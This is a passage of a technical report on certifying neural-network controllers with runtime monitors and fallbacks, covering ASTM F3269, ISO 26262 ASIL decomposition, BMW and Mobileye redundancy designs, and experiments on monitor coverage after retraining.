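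ASTM notes that the coverage can consist of disconnected sets, but the drone has to pass through the second gap to accelerate from hovering to forward flight. The designer therefore has to develop a fallback for the speeds in that gap or let an assured controller fly the transition.

The formula also accepts some points where the system cannot work. At 22 m/s, the drone has Monitor 2 and Fallback 2, so the point counts as covered, but the monitor gives three seconds' warning and the turn takes five. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of the standard, avoid this problem by requiring each point to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger "a suitable recovery function". A formula that did the same would intersect the sets of each fallback and monitor that work together, then combine the results. For the drone, this gives 0–12 and 15–20 m/s.

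Other requirements in F3269 partly make up for this. The monitor must select a suitable fallback, and the designer must account for every delay up to the end of the recovery. A careful designer would therefore find the problem at 22 m/s, but not from the coverage calculation.

RTA System Coverage is a set of points, whereas coverage in the failure budget is a fraction of demands. The set does not measure how often the protection fails at the points inside it.

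### Requirements that affect the failure budget

Several requirements apply to terms in the event tree. In the tree, λ is the rate of demands, φ is the rate of false alarms, m is the chance of a missed demand, f is the chance that the fallback fails after a demand, and g is the chance that it fails after a false alarm.

| Requirement | Terms it affects |
|---|---|
| The assured parts have the assurance level set by the aircraft's specification | m, f, g |
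| The designer quantifies delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | m, f |
| Switching causes no harmful transients, such as a sudden jolt | f, g |
| The system detects and handles failures of its assured parts | m, f, g |
| The fallback uses only assured data and has a command ready | f, g |
| Recommendation only: the specification defines an acceptable false alarm rate | φ |

ASTM F3269 has no requirement for λ. Where it does have a requirement, someone else has to supply the number. For example, the designer must ensure that the system detects a broken fallback, but the standard does not specify how soon, although f and g depend on the detection time.

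The standard also sets no numerical test of independence between the network and the monitor. Its closest guidance is that several monitors "may use functionally dissimilar methods and input parameters" and that designers should use partitioning, which keeps a fault in one part from spreading to others. So a network and a monitor that rely on the same wrong plant model could meet every numbered requirement, unless the review of the monitor's evidence exposed the error.

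### What a certified probability adds

F3269 in effect follows the no-credit policy. Even if a manufacturer proves that its network completes a flight safely with probability at least 0.9999, given the plant model, the monitor and the fallback need the same assurance level as they would for a network with no proof.

The proof is still useful. ASTM recommends that designers not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and a certified probability is good evidence that they have not. The proof can also bound how often the aircraft needs the fallback, but not how often false alarms occur.

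A manufacturer could try to use the proof in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, where numerical targets belong, but there is no accepted way to convert a probability of 0.9999 into an assurance level such as Level C. Aircraft engineers calculate failure rates for hardware that breaks. For design errors, including all software errors, they rely on the rigour of development. An assurance level describes that rigour, so Level A does not mean that a monitor's software fails once in a billion hours.

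### Assurance levels and a network that has none

The designer should set the assurance level according to what would happen if the complex function failed. If the failure could be catastrophic, Nagarajan and colleagues require Level A for every assured part.

Less dangerous operations have lighter requirements. One appendix to the standard describes a German Aerospace Center cargo drone that flies at low altitude over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the fallback ends the flight before it can reach people on the ground. The aircraft is lost, but the safety assessment is mainly about the risk to those people.

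For the assessment itself, ASTM refers designers to several documents, including ARP4754A, a set of aircraft development guidelines that the engineering society SAE published in 2010. ARP4754A allows independent components to have different levels if a hazard can occur only when more than one of them contains an error. For a catastrophic hazard, it offers two options:

- One component has Level A, and the others have at least Level C.
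- Two components have Level B, and any others have at least Level C.

Engineers have to show by argument and analysis that the components are independent in both their requirements and their development. There is no numerical threshold for independence either.

A network with no assurance level fits neither option, because both set a minimum of Level C for the components that the rule covers. The network is one of those components, since an accident requires both a network error and a failure of the protection. F3269 avoids this conflict by leaving the network out of the calculation, so the assured parts must meet Level A on their own, as a single component would have to. This is at least as strict as ARP4754A about the monitor but more lenient about the network, and an authority could reasonably object to the difference.

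SAE replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B in December 2023, two years after the current F3269 appeared. The new edition appears to keep the same options and leave the detailed method to a companion guideline, ARP4761A. If so, the change does not help a network with no assurance level.

Reaching Level C would be difficult for a network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions of F3269, preserves the 2017 explanation. Conventional software assurance expects written requirements, code traceable to them, and evidence that the software does nothing unintended, but a trained network has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements.

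SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are still developing a joint process standard for learned components, according to *GURU* (2026), a November paper on automating engineering work. If the standard eventually gives networks a route to Level C, the first option would become available, but the monitor would still need Level A. The monitor could drop to Level B only if the network also reached Level B.

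US military certification, by contrast, covers the network. In the design that Rowanhill and colleagues analysed under the military airworthiness criteria, every function except data recording counts as safety-critical, including the neural controller's.

### The F-16 as a worked case

The first appendix uses ground collision avoidance as its example and mentions that the F-16's system is already in service. In this example, the pilot is the complex function. ASTM acknowledges that a pilot's licence is a kind of evidence, but says it does not fully address the ways humans fail.

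The input manager would have to check the navigation data, aircraft performance data and digital terrain map that the system uses, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which describes the navigation as precise. The threshold is the moment when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The fallback is the roll and pull-up, which Air Force Reserve Command puts at about five times the force of gravity. RTA System Coverage can include only places where the aircraft has a usable terrain map, because the monitor cannot detect a hill that is missing from the map.

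The F-16's system also has a pilot override, which is hard to reconcile with F3269. Under the standard, only the safety monitor may control the switch, so an override would have to pass through the monitor as assured data, even though it comes from the unassured pilot. An override makes sense for a conscious pilot who can see that the system is wrong, but a neural controller with the same power could cancel a recovery that it needs.

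Avoiding collisions with other aircraft requires a second system. ASTM permits several runtime assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to send the same commands. Ground and air collision avoidance both have to steer the aircraft, so under F3269 they would count as one system with an arbitrator. Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined the two.

The ground collision avoidance system's service record is good, but small. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said on 2 December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel is about to fit it to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals on a page that describes a 2020 installation as a future event, so the count is probably out of date.

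These numbers cannot establish the system's coverage, because they include only successes. Even if the system had never missed a demand, 12 successes in 12 demands would show, at 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 22% of them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths in this kind of accident. That figure must rest on other evidence, perhaps a study of past crashes. DefenceTalk reports 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a US Air Force F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people in total.

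Confidence in the system is high. More than 600 US F-16s had it when Lockheed Martin wrote its page. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports ongoing work to expand and upgrade it, and according to Aviation Week, the US Navy will install it on two more types of jet.

The example is more encouraging about using this architecture with a neural controller than about setting the failure budget. Pilots rarely fly into the ground, and the Air Force had decades of accident records from which to estimate how often they do. A new network has no comparable records from which to estimate how often it will fail.

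### The neural flight control appendix

In another appendix, the complex function includes a neural network. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the design, a simplified version of one that flew an experimental aircraft over two decades. The network supplements a controller that engineers designed from a model of the aircraft. It learns during flight how the real aircraft differs from the model, so that the controller can correct for the difference.

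The fallback is a human safety pilot who takes over when the aircraft behaves badly. This is common in test flights, and the standard explicitly allows a human to act as either the complex function or the fallback. However, the fallback must be assured, and in the F-16 appendix the pilot is the unassured part. Treating the pilot as assured in one case and unassured in the other can be reasonable, since a safety pilot watching for trouble is in a different situation from a fighter pilot in a hard turn. But the designer needs evidence of how quickly and reliably the safety pilot reacts, and F3269 does not specify how much evidence is enough.

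One advantage of the human fallback is that the pilot does not rely on the aircraft model that the network is correcting. If the model is badly wrong and the network fails to learn the correction, the pilot may still land safely.

The appendix treats flights beyond the pilot's sight separately. A safety pilot can't judge the aircraft by watching it on these flights, so an automatic fallback is the obvious alternative. If engineers design that fallback from the same model without the network's corrections, it may perform worst when the aircraft differs most from the model. The network also has the most to learn on those flights, so the fallback could be needed on the same flights where it fails. Level A assurance should expose this weakness, but only if engineers test the fallback against the real aircraft's behaviour as well as the model.

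A third example, from an FAA software specialist, uses both kinds of fallback. An automatic recovery function protects a learning autopilot, and if that function also fails, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

### From the 2017 edition to 2026

The narrower first edition, from 2017, covered the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft and defined complex functions as software that is hard to predict. The 2021 edition, approved in July and published in November, extends the term to hardware and to any function without accepted assurance evidence. ASTM says it may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

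The 2017 edition stated that the complex function "cannot be the only available means of control". The current edition drops that sentence, but its required fallback and coverage rule have much the same effect. A change that matters more for neural networks is that ASTM no longer suggests treating repeated use of the fallback during one mission as a sign that the complex function is not working properly. The current edition instead calls for an acceptable false alarm rate and discourages frequent switching. It is also meant to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which suits a network that engineers keep retraining.

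The 2021 edition is still current, and ASTM lists it as active. The standard's legal standing is less clear. The 2017 text said the standard was expected to become an acceptable means of complying with airworthiness rules. The 2021 text says more cautiously that the standard should provide a way to accept hard-to-certify functions. It adds that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for commercial drones with such functions.

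The FAA can publish a notice when it accepts an industry standard, as it did in August 2022 for an ASTM standard on the remote identification of drones. There seems to be no such notice for F3269, although FAA staff helped write the standard. For each aircraft, a manufacturer relying on F3269 will therefore probably have to agree with the FAA on the assurance level, the numerical target and the evidence of independence.

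## What does ASIL decomposition allow?

F3269 leaves the network out of the assurance calculation, and the car industry has a formal rule with a similar effect. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, gives each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D. ASIL decomposition lets two redundant components share a requirement's level. In one permitted split, one component must meet the full level, and the other, which could be a neural network, needs only the manufacturer's normal quality management.

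### From a hazard to a level

Engineers rate each hazard, in each driving situation where it matters, on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones), exposure from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (common ones), and controllability from C1 (almost anyone could prevent the harm) to C3 (few people could). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level, which can also be found by adding the digits. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM ("quality management").

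*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BMW's system for motorway traffic jams. Another car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the lane ahead. The situation arises about once in 50 hours (E2), nobody would prevent the collision if the system did nothing (C3), and the collision could kill (S3). These ratings add up to 8, so avoiding the collision is an ASIL B requirement. BMW warns that it sacrificed some realism in its examples' numbers for clarity.

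Engineers first assign an ASIL to a safety goal, and every requirement derived from that goal inherits it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the level as a degree of rigour, which determines things like testing techniques and documentation. For example, to handle software errors, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C and adds independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D.

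### Splitting a level

Part 9 of the standard permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level because that level's requirements still apply when engineers integrate the two components and when reviewers confirm the work.

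A requirement's ASIL can be split between two components only if each can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) explains that if engineers can't show sufficient independence, each redundant requirement takes on the original level. If they try to split ASIL D into B(D) + B(D) and can't show it, both components need ASIL D, which is more work than building one ASIL D component.

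### A neural planner at QM

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that suits a neural planner. The study came from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, but its designs are illustrations, not BMW's own. A "nominal path" at QM plans the full trajectory, including everything that makes the ride comfortable. A "safety path" at ASIL D runs alongside it, with its own reduced perception and reduced planner. A checker compares the nominal trajectory with the safe range that the safety path determines. If the trajectory falls outside that range, the safety path takes over. Car engineers often call this pattern doer/checker, or doer/checker/fallback.

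Suppose the nominal path is a neural network, and the safety goal is that the car must never follow an unsafe trajectory. After a D(D) + QM(D) split, the two sides have these duties:

| | Neural planner, QM(D) | Monitor, switch and fallback, ASIL D(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose safe and comfortable trajectories | Reject unsafe trajectories and supply a safe one in time |
| View of the scene | Any sensors and any learned perception | Its own perception, developed to ASIL D |
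| Development | Normal quality management | All the ASIL D methods |
| Separation | No way to corrupt the other side's memory, delay its computing or block its messages | Keeps working whatever the planner does |

The planner still has a safety requirement, even at QM. A designer can't train it to ignore pedestrians and leave them to the monitor, because each side must meet the original requirement alone. Otherwise, the split gives the network almost no safety credit. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) goes further and concludes that, given sufficient independence, engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety. Aircraft guidelines are stricter, since ARP4754A requires at least Level C for a component paired with a Level A component.

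The split also doesn't limit how often the planner may err. If the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100 hours and the manufacturer wants at most 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, the ASIL D side may fail on at most one demand in 100,000. If a retrained planner errs once in ten hours, the limit drops to one demand in a million. The planner is QM(D) and the monitor ASIL D(D) in both cases, so the levels don't reflect this tenfold difference.

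Perception is the hardest duty in the table. If the monitor locates obstacles with the same camera network as the planner, that network has no redundant partner and inherits ASIL D. Decomposition therefore removes most of the burden from learned planning but leaves learned perception with a problem at least as difficult.

Simulations suggest that the pattern is useful in cars. In *SafetyNet* (2021), adding a fallback layer to a learned planner cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. If the fallback layer caused no new collisions, its coverage was about 95%, below the 99.999% needed in the example with one dangerous trajectory in 100 hours.

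*The Safety Shell* (2023) tries to reduce the passivity by using several ordinary planners, so that one may find a way around a hazard before the car has to use the fallback. With two channels, the design kept the journey going more often than the other two-channel designs it was compared with. It still needs a capable fallback planner, and when every option is dangerous, it doesn't choose the least dangerous one.

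### Why the levels can't be multiplied

Many people mistakenly read ASIL decomposition as multiplying probabilities. If the levels are numbered from 0 for QM to 4 for ASIL D, the two halves of every permitted split add up to the original level. This resembles multiplying probabilities by adding their exponents, as if each level were worth a fixed power of ten.

The blocked lane shows why. Werling and colleagues allow it 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. With one encounter in 50 hours, a certain collision if the system does nothing, and a one-in-ten chance that the collision kills someone, the system may fail in at most

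10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of its encounters. That is a very demanding number, yet the hazard is only ASIL B. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, does tie its levels to ranges of failure rates. ISO 26262 uses its table of ratings instead, and Werling and colleagues say that nobody can convert the 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly into an ASIL.

ASILs exist because no statistical method is generally accepted for showing how reliable a piece of software is. Instead, they prescribe methods that worked in past projects. Decomposition allows less rigorous methods where a second component would catch the resulting design errors. These errors are systematic, meaning every copy of the product has them from the start.

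ISO 26262 does set numerical targets for random hardware failures. For an ASIL D function, the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and decomposition doesn't change it. An ordinary ASIL B component needs no calculation of random hardware failures, but two B(D) components still have to meet the ASIL D limit together. If they share a power supply that fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, they exceed the limit however reliable the two components are.

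The hardware arrangement can therefore undo a split that looks sound on a diagram. Ghadhab and colleagues also consider three ASIL B paths with an ASIL D voter, and note that running all of them on one computer "defeats the purpose of the redundant paths". Their method combines a model of how the functions fail with models of the computers and connections they run on, then calculates the failure rate for each arrangement.

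### When the network works as built and is still wrong

Part 9 has a deeper limit for neural networks, because ISO's *Road vehicles* covers hazards from malfunctions and "does not address the nominal performance" of the electronics. If a memory error corrupts a network's weights and the car then fails to detect a pedestrian, that is a malfunction. If the network runs as its developers built it and still fails to detect the pedestrian, the error falls under another standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

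Werling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. No current perception system can do this every time, so enough testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they find, which is reasonable for a programming mistake but impossible for sensor noise.

The boundary between the standards causes little trouble for driver assistance. A lane-keeping system could steer too hard for any driver to correct, so engineers add a simple ASIL D limiter on the steering. Drivers can usually handle the gentler errors that remain, which are often rated only QM. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer might accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and confirm the rate on the road. This arrangement no longer works at Level 3 automation, where the driver may look away until the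 car signals them to take over.

The conditions for decomposition also become hard to meet. Each component has to satisfy the original requirement alone, but engineers combine cameras, radar and lidar because none of them is good enough alone. Redundancy can make such a system much safer without allowing a lower ASIL for any component.

### BMW's Personal Pilot L3

BMW faced this problem with Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues present their framework as the basis for the system's development, release and regulatory approval.

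In normal driving, a "comfort channel" controls the car using combined data from all the sensors. Three other channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, calculate safety limits separately. If the car exceeds the limits from at least two of these channels, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. In a simplified version for the blocked lane, the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of the three channels request it, so a single sensor can neither prevent a necessary stop nor cause an unnecessary one. The comfort channel has no safety-critical function, so it resembles the QM planner.

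The same reduction doesn't apply to the three safety channels. They keep the original ASIL B because each one sometimes misses an obstacle and so can't meet the requirement alone. This is true even though they are separate neural networks with separate training data, and the vote would stop most software faults in one channel from affecting the car.

BMW's gain is in testing. Suppose the three channels each face 1,000 staged encounters and miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a channel without a miss doesn't count as perfect. This gives roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is

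p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, which is still 22 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ allowed for the blocked lane. By the same formula, meeting that limit would take about 2,450 encounters without a miss for each channel, compared with two million without a failure for the whole system.

Werling and colleagues give good reasons for not relying on independence in their final estimate. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Their framework therefore measures how such conditions affect each sensor, then simulates many encounters in which the same conditions act on all the sensors.

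In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, compared with a budget of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for such injuries across all scenarios. The main cause was speed, because a faster car detected the obstacle later with all three sensors and needed longer to stop. A calculation that treated the sensors as independent could have missed much of this risk. The engineers responded by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

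The simulation can include only the dependencies and scenarios that somebody has identified. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazardous scenarios, so BMW also monitors its customers' cars and can disable the system on particular stretches of road. They report that the system is performing within expectations, but give no figures.

BMW's overall criterion is a "positive risk balance", which means fewer injuries than human drivers would cause in the same conditions. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk mainly about robotaxis, Koopman (2024) argues that manufacturers should also avoid negligent driving and an unfair distribution of risk, and show engineering rigour. For example, a system that halved total injuries but injured more pedestrians could still meet BMW's criterion.

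### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback

Mobileye uses a related design but is more optimistic about independence. A majority vote works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, but not when three systems each draw a slightly different lane, because no two answers match. Mobileye therefore replaces the vote with three roles. The Primary produces a trajectory, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the Fallback has its own trajectory ready in case the Guardian rejects the first. Unlike the fallback in a Simplex design, this one is a full self-driving system, and Mobileye doesn't claim it is simpler than the Primary.

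Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about the design. If each part fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the whole system fails with a probability of order ε². Going through the cases gives the exact number when each part fails with probability ε:

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it | ε² |
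| The Primary is wrong, the Guardian objects, and the Fallback is wrong too | ε²(1 − ε) |
| The Primary is right, but the Guardian objects and the Fallback is wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |
| **Total** | **3ε² − 2ε³** |

A two-out-of-three vote gives the same total. The rows are also the branches of the event tree for runtime assurance, with every probability set to ε. About a third of the failures begin with a false alarm.

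The presentation uses one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of ε. The combined system would then fail about once in 330,000 hours, if a failure in one part matters only when another part fails within the same hour. Whether that is good enough depends on the target, and Mobileye's published targets vary widely.

In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive Amnon Shashua estimates that human drivers in the US have an injury accident once in 50,000 hours, assuming an average speed of 10 mph. At 30 mph, the figure would be about 18,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis driving five hours a day would still have an accident every day if it were ten times safer than humans, so Shashua calls for a factor of 1,000, or one accident in 50 million hours. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, aims for one collision in a million or ten million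 hours. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a rate at least as good as that of human drivers and also requires that "unreasonable risk" be eliminated.

The table gives the time between failures that each of the three parts would need. The last column assumes that any two parts fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, as in the earlier example of two channels with the same hard demands.

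| Target for the whole system | Each part, if independent | Each part, if joint failures are 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 390 hours | 3,900 hours |
| 1 million hours | 1,700 hours | 17,000 hours |
| 10 million hours | 5,500 hours | 55,000 hours |
| 50 million hours | 12,000 hours | 120,000 hours |

A system built from parts that each fail once in 1,000 hours would fail much less often than a human driver if the parts failed independently. If joint failures were 100 times as common as independence predicts, the system would fail about once in 3,300 hours, which is much more often than a human driver.

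Mobileye argues for independence mostly by pointing out that the subsystems use different sensors. Shashua compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye also multiplies the subsystems' chances of missing an object, much as its 2017 paper did.

Outside evidence gives some reason for doubt. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, found that networks doing the same vision task can make correlated errors even with separate training data, architectures and training. They describe this as first evidence and limit it to some cases. The result applies less directly to a camera paired with a radar, because the networks they tested all did vision.

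BMW's observation about stationary objects is a bigger problem for this design. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. Suppose the camera correctly calls for braking, but the radar and lidar both fail to detect a stationary car. The Guardian rejects the camera's correct output, the Fallback supplies a wrong one, and the vehicle doesn't brake. Mobileye could reduce this risk with better radar or by assigning the sensors different roles, but to know by how much, it would have to measure how often two sensors fail together.

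Mobileye uses Primary-Guardian-Fallback for only one of four kinds of error, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). Formal driving rules deal with bad planning, ISO 26262 with broken hardware and software bugs, and ISO 21448 with errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track. Primary-Guardian-Fallback is for the rare, unpredictable errors that are left. The company considers it unreasonable to miss a baby lying on the road, however rarely that happens, but reasonable to accept the risk of two tyres going flat at once. This partly meets Koopman's demand for more than a good average.

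### Extending decomposition to misjudgements

Several researchers want redundancy rules to cover wrong outputs from working components as well as faults. Sari and Reuss propose extending dependent failure analysis, the search for causes that could defeat both components, to the technical shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. They consider the whole chain from sensors to perception and decision algorithms. An analysis of two perception channels would then have to account for fog and unusual objects as well as shared power supplies.

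Werling and colleagues suggest analyzing numerically how software faults and performance limits interact. For example, a fault might disable the radar channel just when the camera misses an obstacle. If the analysis showed this to be rare enough, each channel might qualify for a lower ASIL even though neither is perfect. They concede that the analysis would need assumptions the industry has not yet agreed on.

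They would also like ISO 26262 to link its levels to failure rates, as IEC 61508 does, and to let manufacturers set the acceptable risk separately. The table of ratings contains a hidden risk limit that is the same for every hazard, however many hazards there are. Longer use can also raise a system's ASIL, even if the system is safer than a human driver during every hour of use.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply decomposition within the network itself. Each type of sensor gets its own encoder, a part of the network that turns raw data into numerical features. The encoders feed a shared representation of the scene, which should remain usable if one sensor fails. The paper compares this design to redundant subsystems under ISO 26262, but it presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying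 independence to future work.

The outlined implementation makes independence harder to show. It projects the lidar data onto the camera's image and combines the two before a single network processes them. An error in the alignment or in that network would affect the data from both sensors. The shared representation also has no redundant counterpart, so under the current rules it would probably keep the full ASIL.

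Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue against joint training for another reason. In their simple mathematical model, radar and lidar each give an answer that is easy to learn but slightly unreliable, while the camera's answer depends on a combination of inputs that is harder to learn. Training on each sensor separately and then taking a vote reduces the error to about ε². A network trained on all the sensors at once learns the easy signals first and stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as learning the camera alone would take, which is 1,000 times as long if ε is 0.001. The model is artificial and assumes independent sensor errors, but it shows how joint training can waste redundancy in the data.

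### The standards in 2026

ISO marked the 2018 edition of Part 9 for revision in July 2024 but does not appear to have replaced it yet, so the conditions that BMW found restrictive still apply.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It concentrates on training data and development tools. Werling and colleagues followed it for their sensor networks, but it didn't solve their main problem, which was how to divide the car's permitted risk into error rates for each learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to do it. The version they used also recommends the same methods for every ASIL. A manufacturer that wants to develop a neural planner as B(D) rather than QM(D) therefore has no agreed list of the extra work required.

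## How well do monitors catch a learned controller's failures?

Neither the aircraft nor the car standards set the share of a network's failures that a monitor must catch, so that share has to be measured. In the first worked budget, the monitor and fallback together prevented 99.98% of the accidents the network would have caused. Researchers who count accidents with and without a monitor have mostly found that a much smaller share is prevented, from about 40% to 95%.

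Retraining the network can also change a monitor's coverage, and one driving experiment measured by how much.

### One driving network at five stages of training

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) paired the same monitor with five versions of a driving network, each saved at a different point in its training. The network drove a car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor used no machine learning. It located obstacles with lidar, which the network did not use, and estimated from two successive measurements how fast the car was approaching them. If the car came too close to stop comfortably, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

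Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first let the network drive without the monitor and recorded its commands until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Any earlier alarm counted as false. Without this rule, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the researchers could not have told whether the monitor could handle it.

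In default traffic, training between the second and fifth versions cut the crash rate without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per km, while the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The table shows averages over the four traffic levels.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.154 |
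| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.174 |

Version 5 crashed 31% less often than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 13% more often when both ran with it. An engineer who reused version 2's coverage to predict version 5's crash rate with the monitor would have expected 0.107 crashes per km. The actual rate was 0.174, which is 63% higher.

### Why better driving lowered the coverage

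Splitting the crashes in default traffic into those the monitor prevents and those it misses shows what happened:

| Crashes per km | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor prevents | 0.38 | 0.165 |
| Monitor misses | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| **Total without the monitor** | **0.50** | **0.29** |

Training removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, but none of those the monitor missed. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the missed crashes rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km. In terms of the difficulty models, training changed which demands were hard for the network, and the demands that were still hard for the network were more often hard for the monitor too. Using a different sensor did not prevent this. For example, a network might learn to stop for a parked car, avoiding a crash the monitor would have prevented, but still hit a car that pulls out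 too late for anyone to brake.

Retraining makes the whole system less safe whenever the share of missed demands grows by a larger factor than the demand rate shrinks. Between versions 2 and 5, the demand rate fell by a factor of 1.4, but the missed share grew by a factor of 1.6, from about 25% to 42%. With a better monitor, a smaller drop in coverage can have this effect. For example, a drop from 99.99% to 99.98% doubles the missed share.

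Better driving doesn't always reduce coverage. Between versions 1 and 2, crashes without the monitor fell by more than a third, but coverage hardly changed. With the monitor, version 5 was also safer than version 1.

### Limits of the driving experiment

Even the best version of the simulated car crashed about once every 2.4 km without the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. They present the result as proof that improving a network can make a monitored vehicle less safe, so a safety argument can't assume that it won't. The five versions came from a single course of training, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is.

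The drop in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Each traffic level had 600 scenarios, and if most of them ended in a crash, the sampling error in each coverage figure was about two percentage points. The increase from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km is less certain, and in default traffic the difference between the two versions was negligible.

The monitor also could not cause a crash in this set-up, because it could brake only when a crash was already imminent. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps that needed no intervention. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.6% means one step with a false alarm about every 17 seconds on average, although many of these were probably successive steps of the same alarm. A full failure budget would have to include the accidents that false alarms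 cause, which are the φg term in the event tree. On the other hand, the two-second rule may have understated coverage, since a real monitor could have braked earlier.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a more mature network. The closest recent evidence is *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), which tests networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements. A filter protects these networks by looking ahead with an exact simulator. It increased the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of network and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points.

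The paper also counts the episodes that the filter made safe or unsafe, and the counts imply very different coverage in two sets of episodes. In one set of 200, 59 were unsafe without the filter, and the filter made 50 of those safe (85%). In another set of 500, 298 were unsafe without the filter, and it made 122 of those safe (41%) but also made seven safe episodes unsafe. The two sets used different tasks as well as different networks, so the networks may not explain the whole gap. These percentages are shares of simulated episodes, and converting them to an hourly rate would require knowing how often a working robot meets such situations.

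### SafetyNet and the untrained planner

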